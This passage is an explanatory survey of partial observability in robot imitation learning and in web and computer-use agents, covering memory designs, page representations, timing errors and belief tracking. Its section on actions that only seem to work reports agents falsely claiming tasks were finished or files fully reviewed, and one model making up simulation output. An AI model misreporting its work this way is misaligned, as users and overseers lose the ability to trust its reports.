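Success fell on other tasks. SAM2Act+ found both shoes in a box in 8 per cent of episodes, compared with 24 per cent without memory, and SEEK stacked cups correctly in 36 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for SAM2Act. But these are differences of four and three episodes out of 25, which could be due to chance.

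An experiment that changed what the memory stored provides better evidence of harm. SEEK succeeded in only 39 of the 125 counting episodes (31.2 per cent) when its memory stored readings of the robot's joints instead of visual features. With a memory length of zero, it had succeeded in 58 episodes. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), a related study, found that short histories of the robot's own state helped, while long raw histories eventually made control worse.

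On a real arm, SEEK succeeded in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 47 per cent for SAM2Act+ and 13 per cent for π0.5. The test covered four tasks with 25 trials each.

### How extra information can hurt an imitator

The best policy that sees the whole history can't be worse than the best policy that doesn't, so if adding history makes a robot perform worse, the cause must be in how the robot learns.

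Most of these robots learn by imitation. A person demonstrates the task, and training adjusts a network to predict the expert's action from what the robot would have observed:

L = −E[log π(a | h)], averaged over the expert's histories and actions.

At test time, however, the histories come from the robot's own actions, so a clue that predicts the expert's next action in the recordings may be useless.

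de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car. One network sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A second network sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the brake light is on. In the recordings this is nearly always right, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. Mistaking an effect of the expert's action for its cause in this way is called causal confusion.

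To test for it, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks trained with this addition still predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But when they controlled the agent, they needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks trained without it, or never caught up.

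Adding ordinary history to a network's input can have the same effect. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier simulated driving experiment in which one network also received the car's past positions. It predicted held-out expert actions better than a network without that history (a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99, where lower is better), but it drove worse, with an average of 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4 and more than twice as many interventions.

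Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and a single network learns to act on any of them. The designer then runs the network with different subsets and compares the rewards, or asks the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions. In the car example, one could switch on the brake light by hand and see that this doesn't make the driver brake.

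### Copying the last action

Wen and colleagues study the most common form of this confusion, in which the imitator repeats what the expert did a moment ago. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light for 50 steps and then accelerates for 50. A policy that always copies the previous action predicts 98 of the last 99 actions correctly, missing only the one when the light turns green. If this policy drives the car, it starts by braking and never accelerates, because it copies its own previous action.

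They propose two conditions for the problem: the expert's actions change little from one step to the next, and the policy can recover the previous action from its history. Two consecutive images are often enough to recover that action, since they show how the robot has just moved.

When imitators were trained on six simulated bodies, their actions were easier to predict from the previous nine than the expert's were, for all six bodies. The prediction error was an eighth of the expert's for a one-legged hopper and about a fortieth for a humanoid. Imitators that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn less reward. Some simulated cheetahs never started to run because they began at rest and kept repeating the actions that kept them there.

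Removing all trace of the previous action from the representation z would go too far, because the previous action really does help to predict the next one. Wen and colleagues instead train a second network to guess the previous action from z and the correct next action, and train the encoder to make that guess hard. In terms of entropy, the encoder tries to keep

H(aₜ₋₁ | z, aₜ)

high. This removes only what z contains about the old action that the new one doesn't also reveal. The imitators improved significantly across the test tasks.

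### Too few of the possible histories

Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that the underlying problem, beyond copying, is poor coverage, because demonstrations contain only a tiny part of the histories a robot might produce. If the scene could look noticeably different in ten ways at each remembered moment, one image gives ten cases to learn, but five images give up to 100,000 combinations, most of which never occur in a demonstration. Experts also make few mistakes, so the recordings rarely show histories that include one.

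In three simulated tasks, the current image is not enough for the robot to choose its next action. In the first, the robot puts two lemons in a bowl and then presses a button, but each lemon becomes invisible when it touches the bowl. In the second, it enters the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions change between episodes. Remembering the last digit entered isn't enough, because the digit after a 1 can be 1, 2 or 3. In the third, the robot receives a four-digit password with a repeated digit at the start of each episode and has to enter it.

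A policy with a few evenly spaced past images had some success on these tasks, but it did much worse than one that received the hidden count directly. Making the network predict 50 future actions at a time instead of 10 helped. To see why, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a classifier to read the number of pressed buttons from the network's features. The classifier's error grew 7.2-fold from expert recordings to the robot's own runs with short predictions, and 2.9-fold with long ones. The benefit remained even if the robot carried out only the first 10 of the 50 actions before predicting again, so it came from what the network had learned, not from less frequent decisions.

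Because the robot needs to know how many buttons it has pressed, the researchers added a loss that trained the image encoder to predict the true count for the fixed password. The predictions improved on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, little better than a one-in-seven guess. The share of digits the robot entered correctly also fell, from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent, or from about four of the seven to just over one.

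The extra loss rewarded any feature that tracked the count in the expert's recordings, including features that stop tracking it once the robot hesitates or misses. As in the brake light example, the network relies on the wrong evidence, although here it is predicting the right quantity. The experiment covers only one task and doesn't prove that every such loss is harmful, but it shows that a robot's memory can get worse even when the designer chooses the right thing for it to remember.

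More direct evidence for the coverage explanation comes from a real robot that swaps mugs in a coffee machine. With 200 demonstrations, the policy given evenly spaced past images succeeded in 5 per cent of trials. Adding demonstrations made it worse at first, perhaps because they showed more varied behaviour, but with enough of them it caught up with the best method.

### Keeping only the key frames

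That method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), gives the network less of the robot's history. Suppose a robot has to put two spoonfuls of sugar in a coffee and misses the spoon three times. Its full history looks unlike any of the demonstrations. If the robot keeps only the images in which sugar drops into the cup, its history looks the same as that of an expert who never missed.

A vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) picks out these key frames. Once a second, it receives the current and previous images from the robot's wrist cameras and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drawer is open. Let φ(o) be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The robot keeps the first image of each run of yeses:

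K = { t : φ(oₜ) = 1 and φ(oₜ₋₁) = 0 }.

The policy then acts on the current image and the images in K. The model takes three to five seconds to answer, so Sobol Mark and colleagues train the policy to work with the delay by hiding key frames less than three seconds old.

One experiment compared BPP with three other policies on a real two-armed robot. The first received only the current image, and the second also received evenly spaced past images. The third added a training loss for predicting its own past actions.

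| Task | Current image | Past images | Past images and actions | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Find keys in six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap two mugs | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 70 per cent is relative, because 53.6 is about 1.7 times 31.8. The puzzle figures are partial scores, and BPP completed the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 trials, the same number as the policy that predicted its past actions.

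With a policy that saw only the current image, the robot opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly, or pressed the finish button after one handful. With evenly spaced past images, it sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty hand, as if replaying a demonstration. Predicting past actions helped when those actions showed how far the robot had got, as in the puzzle, but not with the marshmallows, because the arm pulls away from the pile in the same way whether or not it has picked any up.

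On all three simulated tasks, BPP did better than every other policy without access to the hidden count. With the four-digit password, it also did better than the policy that received the count. After training on key frames, the network also still tracked the count on its own runs.

BPP leaves part of the problem to the person who writes the question. For the marshmallows, the prompt tells the model to answer yes if the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before. An empty gripper can fit that description, and Sobol Mark and colleagues saw the model count an empty-handed drop as a success, which made the robot press the button too early. In the mug task, the delay sometimes made a key frame arrive after the robot had to decide. Giving the robot the image it needed from the start raised success from 60 to 70 per cent, so the model's mistakes explain only some of the failures. In the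 drawer task, most failures came from situations missing from the demonstrations, such as dropping the keys inside a drawer.

### Mistaking waiting for work

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, November 2026) demonstrated another weakness of evenly spaced images. Zhang and An studied the policy that had the best results on a set of robot memory tasks. The policy keeps 32 images spread evenly over the episode, each marked with its time. In one task, the robot has to pick up and place a cube up to five times and then press a button.

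Making the simulated robot pause twice for five seconds cut its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50. It succeeded in all 16 episodes that required only one repetition and failed the other 34, nearly always because it pressed the button too early. When the robot paused but the images from the pauses were kept out of its memory, it succeeded 45 times, so the harm came from remembering those images.

The explanation is similar to the one for the brake light. People and scripts demonstrate the task at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone correctly predicts the number of finished repetitions in 89 per cent of cases. The policy had learned to use elapsed time. When Zhang and An multiplied the time marks by 1.5 and changed nothing else, successes fell to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. When they halved the marks, the robot made extra repetitions.

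A policy trained without the time marks still succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes with pauses, because the images from the pauses still took up places in its memory. Adding pauses to the training data didn't fix the failure either, and it made the policy worse at counting when there were no pauses. Storing events instead of moments, by skipping any stretch in which the world returns to an earlier state, recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining. A key-frame memory should have the same advantage, since waiting doesn't produce events such as a drawer opening or sugar dropping into a cup.

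### Two memories that need no key frames

Key frames require someone to say in advance which events matter. Other designs from 2026 try to learn this from the recordings.

Huang, Zhang and Xie (2026), in *PREM*, added a visual memory of fixed size to π0.5. The network predicts what its next camera image will look like in terms of visual features, and compares the prediction with what arrives. Each part of the memory then changes according to

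z ← z + β(z̃ − z),

where z̃ is the proposed new content. β is larger where the prediction was further off than elsewhere in the image, so the memory changes most where something unexpected happened.

On five simulated tasks that depend on earlier images, average success rose from 14.4 to 83.8 per cent. Four of the tasks reached 98 per cent or more, but the fifth reached only 22. On 35 tasks with moving objects, where recent motion matters more than distant events, success rose from 9.6 to 20.7 per cent. About half of that gain came from adding the memory, and the rest from training it to predict and letting prediction errors control the updates.

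The policy in *Remember what you did?* learns to remember its own actions, which can reveal a failed push or a locked door better than an image can. A recurrent network first learns to reconstruct the rough shape of everything the arm has done so far. At each step, it then passes one of 128 codes to the part that chooses the next movement. The robot was tested on four real tasks. It succeeded in 11 of 15 trials on a task in which a peg fits only one of three holes, and in 7 of 10 trials on each of the others. The four rival policies succeeded only on the peg task, where two of them completed 4 and 5 of 15 trials, about what one would expect from a single guess.

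This seems to contradict the finding that access to past actions encourages copying. The difference may be how much detail the memory keeps. When the researchers removed the limit of 128 codes on a simulated pushing task, success fell from 94 to 60 per cent, and they concluded that the policy had started to recognise particular demonstrations. They also compared two versions of the limited memory, one that stayed fixed after it had learned to reconstruct past actions and one that kept adapting while the policy learned to act. The adapted memory reconstructed past actions much less accurately, with an error of 1.46 compared with 0.35, but the robot succeeded 94 per cent of the time with it and 80 per cent with the fixed one.

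## What do web and computer agents fail to see?

A web agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that repeatedly reads a page and chooses an action such as a click. Unlike a robot's surroundings, a web page exists as both text and a picture, so the agent's designer can choose which version the agent reads, but each version leaves out different information.

### From the database to the window

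A website keeps its data in a database on a server. The server sends part of that data to the browser, which builds a document tree with an element for each heading, table row and button. The browser then works out where each element goes and which elements cover others, and draws the page. The window shows only the part of the page that fits. Two windows can therefore look the same even when the databases behind them differ.

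HTML is the document tree written out as text. It includes the nesting of elements, link addresses and elements that the page currently hides, but not the contents of pictures or data that the server has not sent. It is also very long. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one page in WorkArena, a set of office tasks, takes up between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens (pieces of words).

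An accessibility tree, made for screen readers, is a much shorter listing than the page's HTML. It gives each element a role, a name and sometimes a value. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia home page as HTML, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The HTML includes the address behind the "Home" link, while the accessibility tree gives only the link's role, name and status (visible and clickable). The screenshot shows the page's text and layout.

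Shortening the page can remove useful structure. *Region4Web* (2026) describes how BrowserGym, a common framework for running web agents, drops wrapper elements that have no properties. Those wrappers often group related items, so a page of separate groups can turn into one flat list. *Region4Web* instead keeps a wrapper if at least two of its branches contain something visible.

The names in the tree also depend on the people who built the page. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined recordings of Android apps from 2024 that researchers use to train agents. About 43 per cent of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls such as text fields and switches, the figure was 73 per cent, or 69 per cent if hint text counts as a name. These figures are somewhat too high because some images are only decoration, and they cover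 phone apps, not websites. But *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports the same kind of gap on many websites and recommends combining the tree with screenshots.

A screenshot shows colours, positions, charts and overlaps, but not link addresses, the contents of closed menus or anything beyond the edge of the window. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses screenshots alone for its main results because every desktop program, phone and website can supply them, while many don't supply a clean tree.

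### Filtering a list

Suppose an agent has to find the urgent requests in a help desk's list of 500. The server has sent the first 20, and 12 of them fit in the window. A funnel icon opens the filter, and a cookie notice covers the button that applies it.

| Fact the agent may need | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The icon opens the filter | if the code contains a clue | if the developer named it | yes, from its shape |
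| The notice covers the button | if layout rules are included | usually not | yes |
| What request 15 says | yes | yes | after scrolling |
| What request 400 says | no | no | no |

Request 400 is in none of the three views, so the agent has to act to see it, for example by applying the filter. If the agent instead counted the urgent requests among the 20 it had received, it could read every row correctly and still give the wrong total because it was missing information. Overlooking an urgent request in row 3 would be misperception.

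### When a longer input helps

Enomoto and colleagues compared these views on 330 WorkArena tasks, such as filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering equipment. An agent had up to 15 steps and acted by giving the identifier of a page element. The HTML in this experiment included layout rules and averaged about 57,000 input tokens per step for GPT-5.1, compared with 6,700 for the accessibility tree.

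| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | no image input |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | no image input |

At high effort, a model writes more reasoning before it acts. Switching from the tree to HTML raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 17.5 percentage points at high effort and 8.8 at low effort, but lowered gpt-oss-20b's by 18.8 points at high effort.

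HTML contains nearly everything that the tree does, so gpt-oss-20b's worse performance with HTML must come from how it handles the longer input. Similarly, robots trained by imitation did worse with extra history because they used it badly.

HTML helped most with list filtering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48 more tasks with HTML than with the tree (task counts here are converted from percentages), and 39 of these were filtering tasks. GPT-5.1 at high effort gained 29 filtering tasks, 22 sorting tasks and 10 chart-reading tasks, but lost 6 form-filling tasks. The smaller open models mostly lost on forms and on ordering from a catalogue. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort, ordering accounted for 37 lost tasks out of 90.

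Some of GPT-5.1's gain from HTML came from formatting, because the HTML used tags while the tree used indentation. When Enomoto and colleagues wrote the tree with tags as well, GPT-5.1's score with the tree rose from 55.8 to 60.0 per cent, which reduced the gain from HTML to 13.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 11.2 points from HTML with tags but only 2.7 from HTML with indentation. HTML still helped both models and still hurt the two gpt-oss models, but the size of the effect depended on formatting.

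To find out why, they counted the actions that the browser rejected. Two kinds of error changed most.

- A blocked click fails because another element lies on top of the target. These errors became rarer with HTML for every model examined, especially the stronger ones. The likely reason is that the layout rules specify which element is in front.
- A reference to a missing element names an identifier that isn't on the page. These errors rose sharply for gpt-oss-20b with HTML and hardly changed for GPT-5.1. They also rose for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small budget for reasoning, but not with a large one.

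The explanation for blocked clicks is a hypothesis, because nobody removed the layout rules to see whether the errors came back. The count also leaves out any click that the browser accepts on the wrong element.

Adding past observations improved results more consistently than adding HTML, though by less than HTML improved the strongest models. With the tree as input, adding the previous four pages raised the score of GPT-5.1 at high effort from 55.8 to 58.8 per cent and that of gpt-oss-20b from 46.4 to 46.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash with little reasoning gained the most, rising from 28.5 to 39.4 per cent. Agents with a history tended to repeat their last action less often. In most cases, giving agents only what had changed at each of the last nine steps worked about as well as giving them nine whole pages, and used about a third of the tokens.

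The best view therefore depends on the model as well as on how much information the view contains, because the model has to find the relevant part and use it. The tree leaves out too much for GPT-5.1, while gpt-oss-20b has trouble finding what it needs in the HTML. Replacing an agent's model may change which view is best, even if the website stays the same.

### Invented page elements

Models also refer to missing elements when given a short list of valid choices. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a list of the possible actions on each page of a live website. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list.

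The invented elements usually matched the action the model was attempting. When the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't in the list, although it could have clicked "Shop" to reach the cars. Other invented elements had names such as "Explore" and "Find". The model seems to have chosen a plan that suits most websites, then invented the element that the plan required.

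In this case, the list was complete, and a careful reader would have seen that it contained no way to search. This differs from leaving a real search box without a name, because then the agent lacks a fact about the page.

Aghzal and colleagues could often predict an invented action before the model wrote anything, using a linear probe trained on the model's internal activations at the end of its input. Given one invented and one valid action, the probe ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 80 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe found corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions but spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. This correction is not yet dependable, because it lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the list was written.

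### When the text and the picture disagree

Many agents receive a screenshot and the page's text together. The two can conflict, for example when a clock or price changes after the software copies the text but before it takes the screenshot. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested which one a model relies on when they conflict.

In their main test, they changed one label in the text and left the screenshot alone. On one page, a button visibly reads "Reservations" while the edited text says "Budget Truck". They first checked that the model could read the button from the screenshot alone. Their measure counts only the cases that pass this check:

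gap = Pr(answer follows the text | model reads the screenshot correctly on its own).

On 120 web pages, seven models read between 85 and 93 per cent of the labels correctly from the screenshot alone. When they were also given conflicting text, they followed it in 30 to 75 per cent of the cases they had read correctly. GPT-5.4 did so in 51 per cent. Two people given the same kind of conflict followed the text 3 per cent of the time.

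The problem also occurs without edits. On live websites, four open models followed outdated text in 38 to 88 per cent of cases, but the test had only 42 cases from 11 sites. Zhang and colleagues asked models about 114 elements that were in the text for a phone screen but not on the screen itself. Three of the models said these elements were visible 75 to 99 per cent of the time, and a fourth did so 19 per cent of the time.

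These models read the correct value but rely on the wrong source. Giving them only the screenshot would prevent this, but it would also remove the text, which is a useful backup. Blurring the relevant part of the image reduced accuracy to about chance, and correct text brought it back to at least 95 per cent.

Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot is authoritative fixed most of its wrong answers, reducing the gap from 51 to 5 per cent. A similar instruction did little for agents that acted by choosing an element from a text list. They still picked the wrongly labelled element at least 92 per cent of the time, probably because the action refers to the list. One model followed the text 98 per cent of the time when it had to name an element by its label, but only 11 per cent when it gave a position on the screen. However, when it gave positions, it made errors 43 per cent of the time even when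 text and picture agreed.

A more effective remedy was to crop the screenshot around the chosen element and check whether the crop shows the right thing. If it doesn't, the agent checks the other elements. This lowered the error rate under conflict from nearly 100 per cent to between 56 and 75 per cent, but added about two model calls per action.

### Screens that change while the model thinks

Even an accurate screenshot shows a past state of the page by the time an agent acts on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a news website. The agent sees the page and decides to click on an article. While it is deciding, an advertisement finishes loading and covers part of the article, so the click opens the advertisement.

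The delay arises because the model takes seconds to interpret the page and choose an action. Meanwhile, scripts, timers and server replies keep changing the page. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while choosing an action. People don't need one, and modern sites depend on being able to update at any time.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, define two timing errors. Let o(t) be what the screen shows at time t. The agent takes a screenshot at time t and carries out action a at a later time t′. Let v(a, o) be 1 if the action is valid on screen o, and 0 otherwise. The action is stale if

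v(a, o(t)) = 1 but v(a, o(t′)) = 0.

A stale action is one that was right for the screen the agent saw but is wrong now because the screen has changed. The agent lacks information, since even a perfect reader of the old screenshot could make the same click.

The second error comes from looking too soon after an action. If the screen is ready for the next decision at time t_ready, an observation at t_next is premature when

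t_next < t_ready.

Most agents wait for a fixed time after each action. If a page needs two seconds to load, a one-second wait captures a half-finished page and a five-second wait wastes three seconds. Su and colleagues express the total waste of one step as

W = max(0, t_next − t_ready) + c · (number of timing errors),

where c is the cost of a step spent on a stale action or a premature observation. In the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, the fixed wait ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. A screen that has stopped moving isn't always ready, because a page may pause while it loads.

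The proposed remedy, NightWatch, is a small second model that checks the screen up to ten times a second. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent needs is still there. Simple rules then turn the answers into three kinds of intervention.

- While the agent is reasoning, a new dialog, error or page makes it start again from the current screen.
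- Just before an action, the system cancels it if the target has moved, changed or disappeared.
- After an action, the agent looks again as soon as the screen seems ready.

In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. The watcher cancelled the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent's next click was correct.

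The main test ran 100 desktop tasks three times each, with the same agent throughout.

| | Fixed waits | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Stale actions, share of steps | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Premature observations, share of steps | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Time per task outside the agent's model calls | 197 s | 133 s |
| Tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |

The difference in completed tasks is smaller than the variation between runs, so the benefit here is speed. Total time per task, including the model's reasoning, fell by 8 per cent. The agent took nearly 30 steps per task, so it avoided about 2.5 stale actions per task. The watcher interrupted or cancelled something only about 0.5 times per task, so better-timed observations seem to account for most of the improvement.

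On 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages, success rose from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent with a large model and did not change with a smaller one. The gain could be chance, since another version of the fixed-wait agent scored 33.3 per cent on the same tasks. The evidence that cancelling outdated actions works is clearer. When Su and colleagues switched off only cancellation, the share of actions whose target had changed before they took effect rose from 3.6 to 15.9 per cent.

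The method can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can produce one action, because every observation is out of date before the agent can act on it. It also doesn't tell the agent what happened between screenshots. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) addresses this by turning frames from between the steps into a written description. The description can tell the agent about a message that appeared and vanished, but it can't stop the agent from clicking based on a screen that has since changed.

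### Actions that only seem to work

Even when a page stays still and the agent has plenty of time, the page may not show whether an action worked. If a form displays "Saved" even when the server has stored nothing, success and failure are aliased, meaning they look the same to the agent.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) created such situations on purpose in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They ran 519 tasks on copies of seven websites, once normally and once with a fault such as a slow reply, a hidden button or a false success message. A competent user could detect and work around every fault. They judged success by the data on the server, regardless of what the agent reported.

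Six agents that read the page as text completed 33 to 72 per cent of the normal tasks and 15 to 45 per cent of those with faults. When one of them declared a faulty task finished, it was wrong 54 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. These error rates don't show how often agents are wrong on ordinary websites, because every task counted in them contained a fault.

False success messages were especially harmful. They appeared in 504 runs, and 70 per cent of those runs failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase, received a false confirmation and stopped at step 5 without checking the order's status. The page it saw didn't show the status, but the model could have found it by opening the order again.

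Like listening for the tiger, reloading a page changes nothing except what the agent knows. Let q be the probability that an apparently successful save has failed, L the loss if nobody notices, and c the cost of checking. If the agent can repair any failure it finds, checking is worthwhile when

qL > c.

If an unnoticed failure is 50 times as bad as a reload, the agent should reload to check whenever more than 2 per cent of apparent successes are actually failures.

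The faults lowered people's success rates less than the agents'. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's success rate fell by 10.0 percentage points on the first attempt and by 5.7 when they repeated the task. The six agents' success rates fell by 17.9 to 27.6 points on the full set.

Yin and colleagues also tested three agents that saw only screenshots. Even without faults, their success rates were 21 to 51 points lower than those of the same models with page text. Of their classified failures, 57 per cent involved mistakes such as repeating a click that had no effect, compared with 7 per cent for the text-based agents. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of text, because the two groups ran in different software. According to *ComponentBench* (2026), the framework that the text-based agents used also offers a richer set of tools.

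Agents also falsely report completion when no faults have been planted. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents changed bookings and orders through software tools. Among the failed runs, the agent claimed success in 45 per cent of airline cases and 47 per cent of retail cases, but in only 3 per cent of telecom cases. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which may explain the difference, but Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more settings where the customer can check.

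These percentages are the share of failed runs that the agent had reported as successes, whereas Yin and colleagues measured the share of claimed successes that were false. Most of Advani's airline and retail runs succeeded. If all of those successful runs also ended with a claim of success, only about 11 or 12 per cent of such claims were false.

An agent may also make a false report when it has all the information needed for a true one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review collections of files, and those that had read less than a tenth claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of them. Unlike the result of a failed save, the list of files an agent has opened is in its history.

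Many failures would remain even with better observations. For *CUADebug* (2026), experts traced 204 failed desktop runs to the step where each first went wrong. They attributed 110 to reasoning and control, and the rest to perception, choosing or operating the wrong control, outside faults and other causes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also looks for the earliest decisive error, and distinguishes clicking the wrong control from losing earlier information or skipping a check. All three errors may leave the same form unsaved, but reloading the page before reporting success would fix only the skipped check.

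## Can a written record of past steps serve as the state?

An agent built on a language model usually stores its past as text. Before each action, its software gives the model the task and every observation and action so far, in order. If nothing is cut, this transcript is the whole history h in words, so it meets both conditions for an information state. It predicts the next reward as well as h does, and it can be updated by appending the latest action and observation. An agent that keeps the whole transcript therefore loses nothing in principle.

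Using the transcript is harder because the model has to work out from the text what is true now, and the text grows at every step. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied web tasks in which the full transcript reached about 90,000 tokens by step 30. Designers often replace the transcript with a summary, which can leave things out or get them wrong.

### Having the evidence and working out the belief

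Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that language-model agents do badly under partial observability because they lack "a sufficient statistic of history", and that no amount of reasoning over raw text makes up for it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a complete transcript is a sufficient statistic, though a long one, and they concede that the history determines the belief.

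In the tiger problem, hearing left, right, left gives the same belief as hearing left, left, right. An agent that acts on the belief does the same thing after both, but a language model may not, because the two texts differ. Chattopadhayay and Halder also note that software may cut old entries to fit the model's input. Cutting loses information, so the agent then has to remember more or look again. If the transcript is complete but the model misjudges it, the agent needs a better calculation instead.

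Their system calculates the belief outside the language model. After each step, a small program updates it exactly, using transition and observation probabilities that the designer supplies. The language model receives a table of the resulting probabilities and a fixed description of the task, but never the transcript. They prove that this combination is a valid policy for the belief MDP, but not that it is a good one, since the language model still chooses the actions. The guarantees fail if the supplied probabilities are wrong, and few designers have such probabilities for a real website. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tries to learn them from observations, starting from a language model's general knowledge.

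Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the system on the tiger problem and on a simulated attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or not. They planned six baselines, including ReAct, a standard agent that reads a growing transcript. To save money, they ran only two, and neither received the transcript. The experiment therefore compared a calculated belief with one the model wrote itself, but did not test whether an agent can do as well by reasoning over its full history. All three agents used GPT-4o, with 40 episodes per task.

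| | Latest observation only | Belief written by the model | Calculated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: opened the safe door | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Tiger: listens per episode | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Tiger: average return | −12.0 | −12.0 | 3.1 |
| Network: average return | −5.4 | 7.9 | −2.8 |

Both baselines opened a door on their first move, after a single hearing, when the belief is only 0.85 and opening loses 6.5 on average. The agent with the calculated belief usually listened again. But the agent with the written belief made just one decision per episode, so it could never update what it had written. The 95 per cent is also uncertain, because a second run of 25 episodes with the same settings gave 84 per cent. In the network task, the differences in return could easily be due to chance.

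### What models can do with the full record

Reasoning over text can recover the belief, at least when the history is short. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the starting probabilities, the exact distributions behind every measurement and all the results so far. They then asked it for the probability of each class and compared its answers with those from Bayes' rule.

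With reasoning switched off, all five models tested (Qwen2.5-32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-35B) ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal agent did. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent. In a harder version with no closed formula for the probabilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but made up the output when it had no way to run one. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

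This is good evidence that text plus reasoning can serve as the state, but the test was easy. It gave the models all the probabilities and at most six results, and the hidden fact never changed.

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested longer records of a state that does change. Their logs record when services gain, lose and regain permission to use a resource, and the model has to decide whether a given service may act now. The log is complete and the rules are known, so replaying it always gives the right answer. Qwen2.5-14B scored 83 per cent after 8 events but 48 per cent after 256, no better than guessing, which scores 50 per cent. A much stronger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95 per cent after 256 events and 87 per cent after 1,024. When it received the current state instead of the 1,024-event log, it scored 99 per cent and read about a twentieth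 as many tokens.

The log contains everything, so missing information can't explain the lost accuracy. In two Qwen models, most of the loss came from unrelated events. Adding events about other services clearly lowered performance, while raising the number of changes to the service in question from 3 to 17 made little measurable difference.

A long chain of steps does not by itself make a model fail. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns data into a short code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It returned the correct code in most of the runs that finished. If errors are independent and equally likely at every call, a success rate above half requires at least 99.6 per cent accuracy per call, because 0.9965¹⁹⁶ ≈ 0.5.

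One difference may be that MD5 has a compact running state, which the model can carry from call to call without searching a long log. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) supports this. On tasks with 120 dependent steps, agents that kept a running result at every step succeeded 30 times out of 30, while agents that worked from the full transcript succeeded 8 times out of 30. A simple scratchpad was as accurate as the paper's more elaborate system. The researchers developed the system and the test together, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks.

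An agent may form the right belief and still not use it. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by giving them evidence about a hidden quantity over many turns. Larger models were better at inferring the quantity, but better inference did not reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next.

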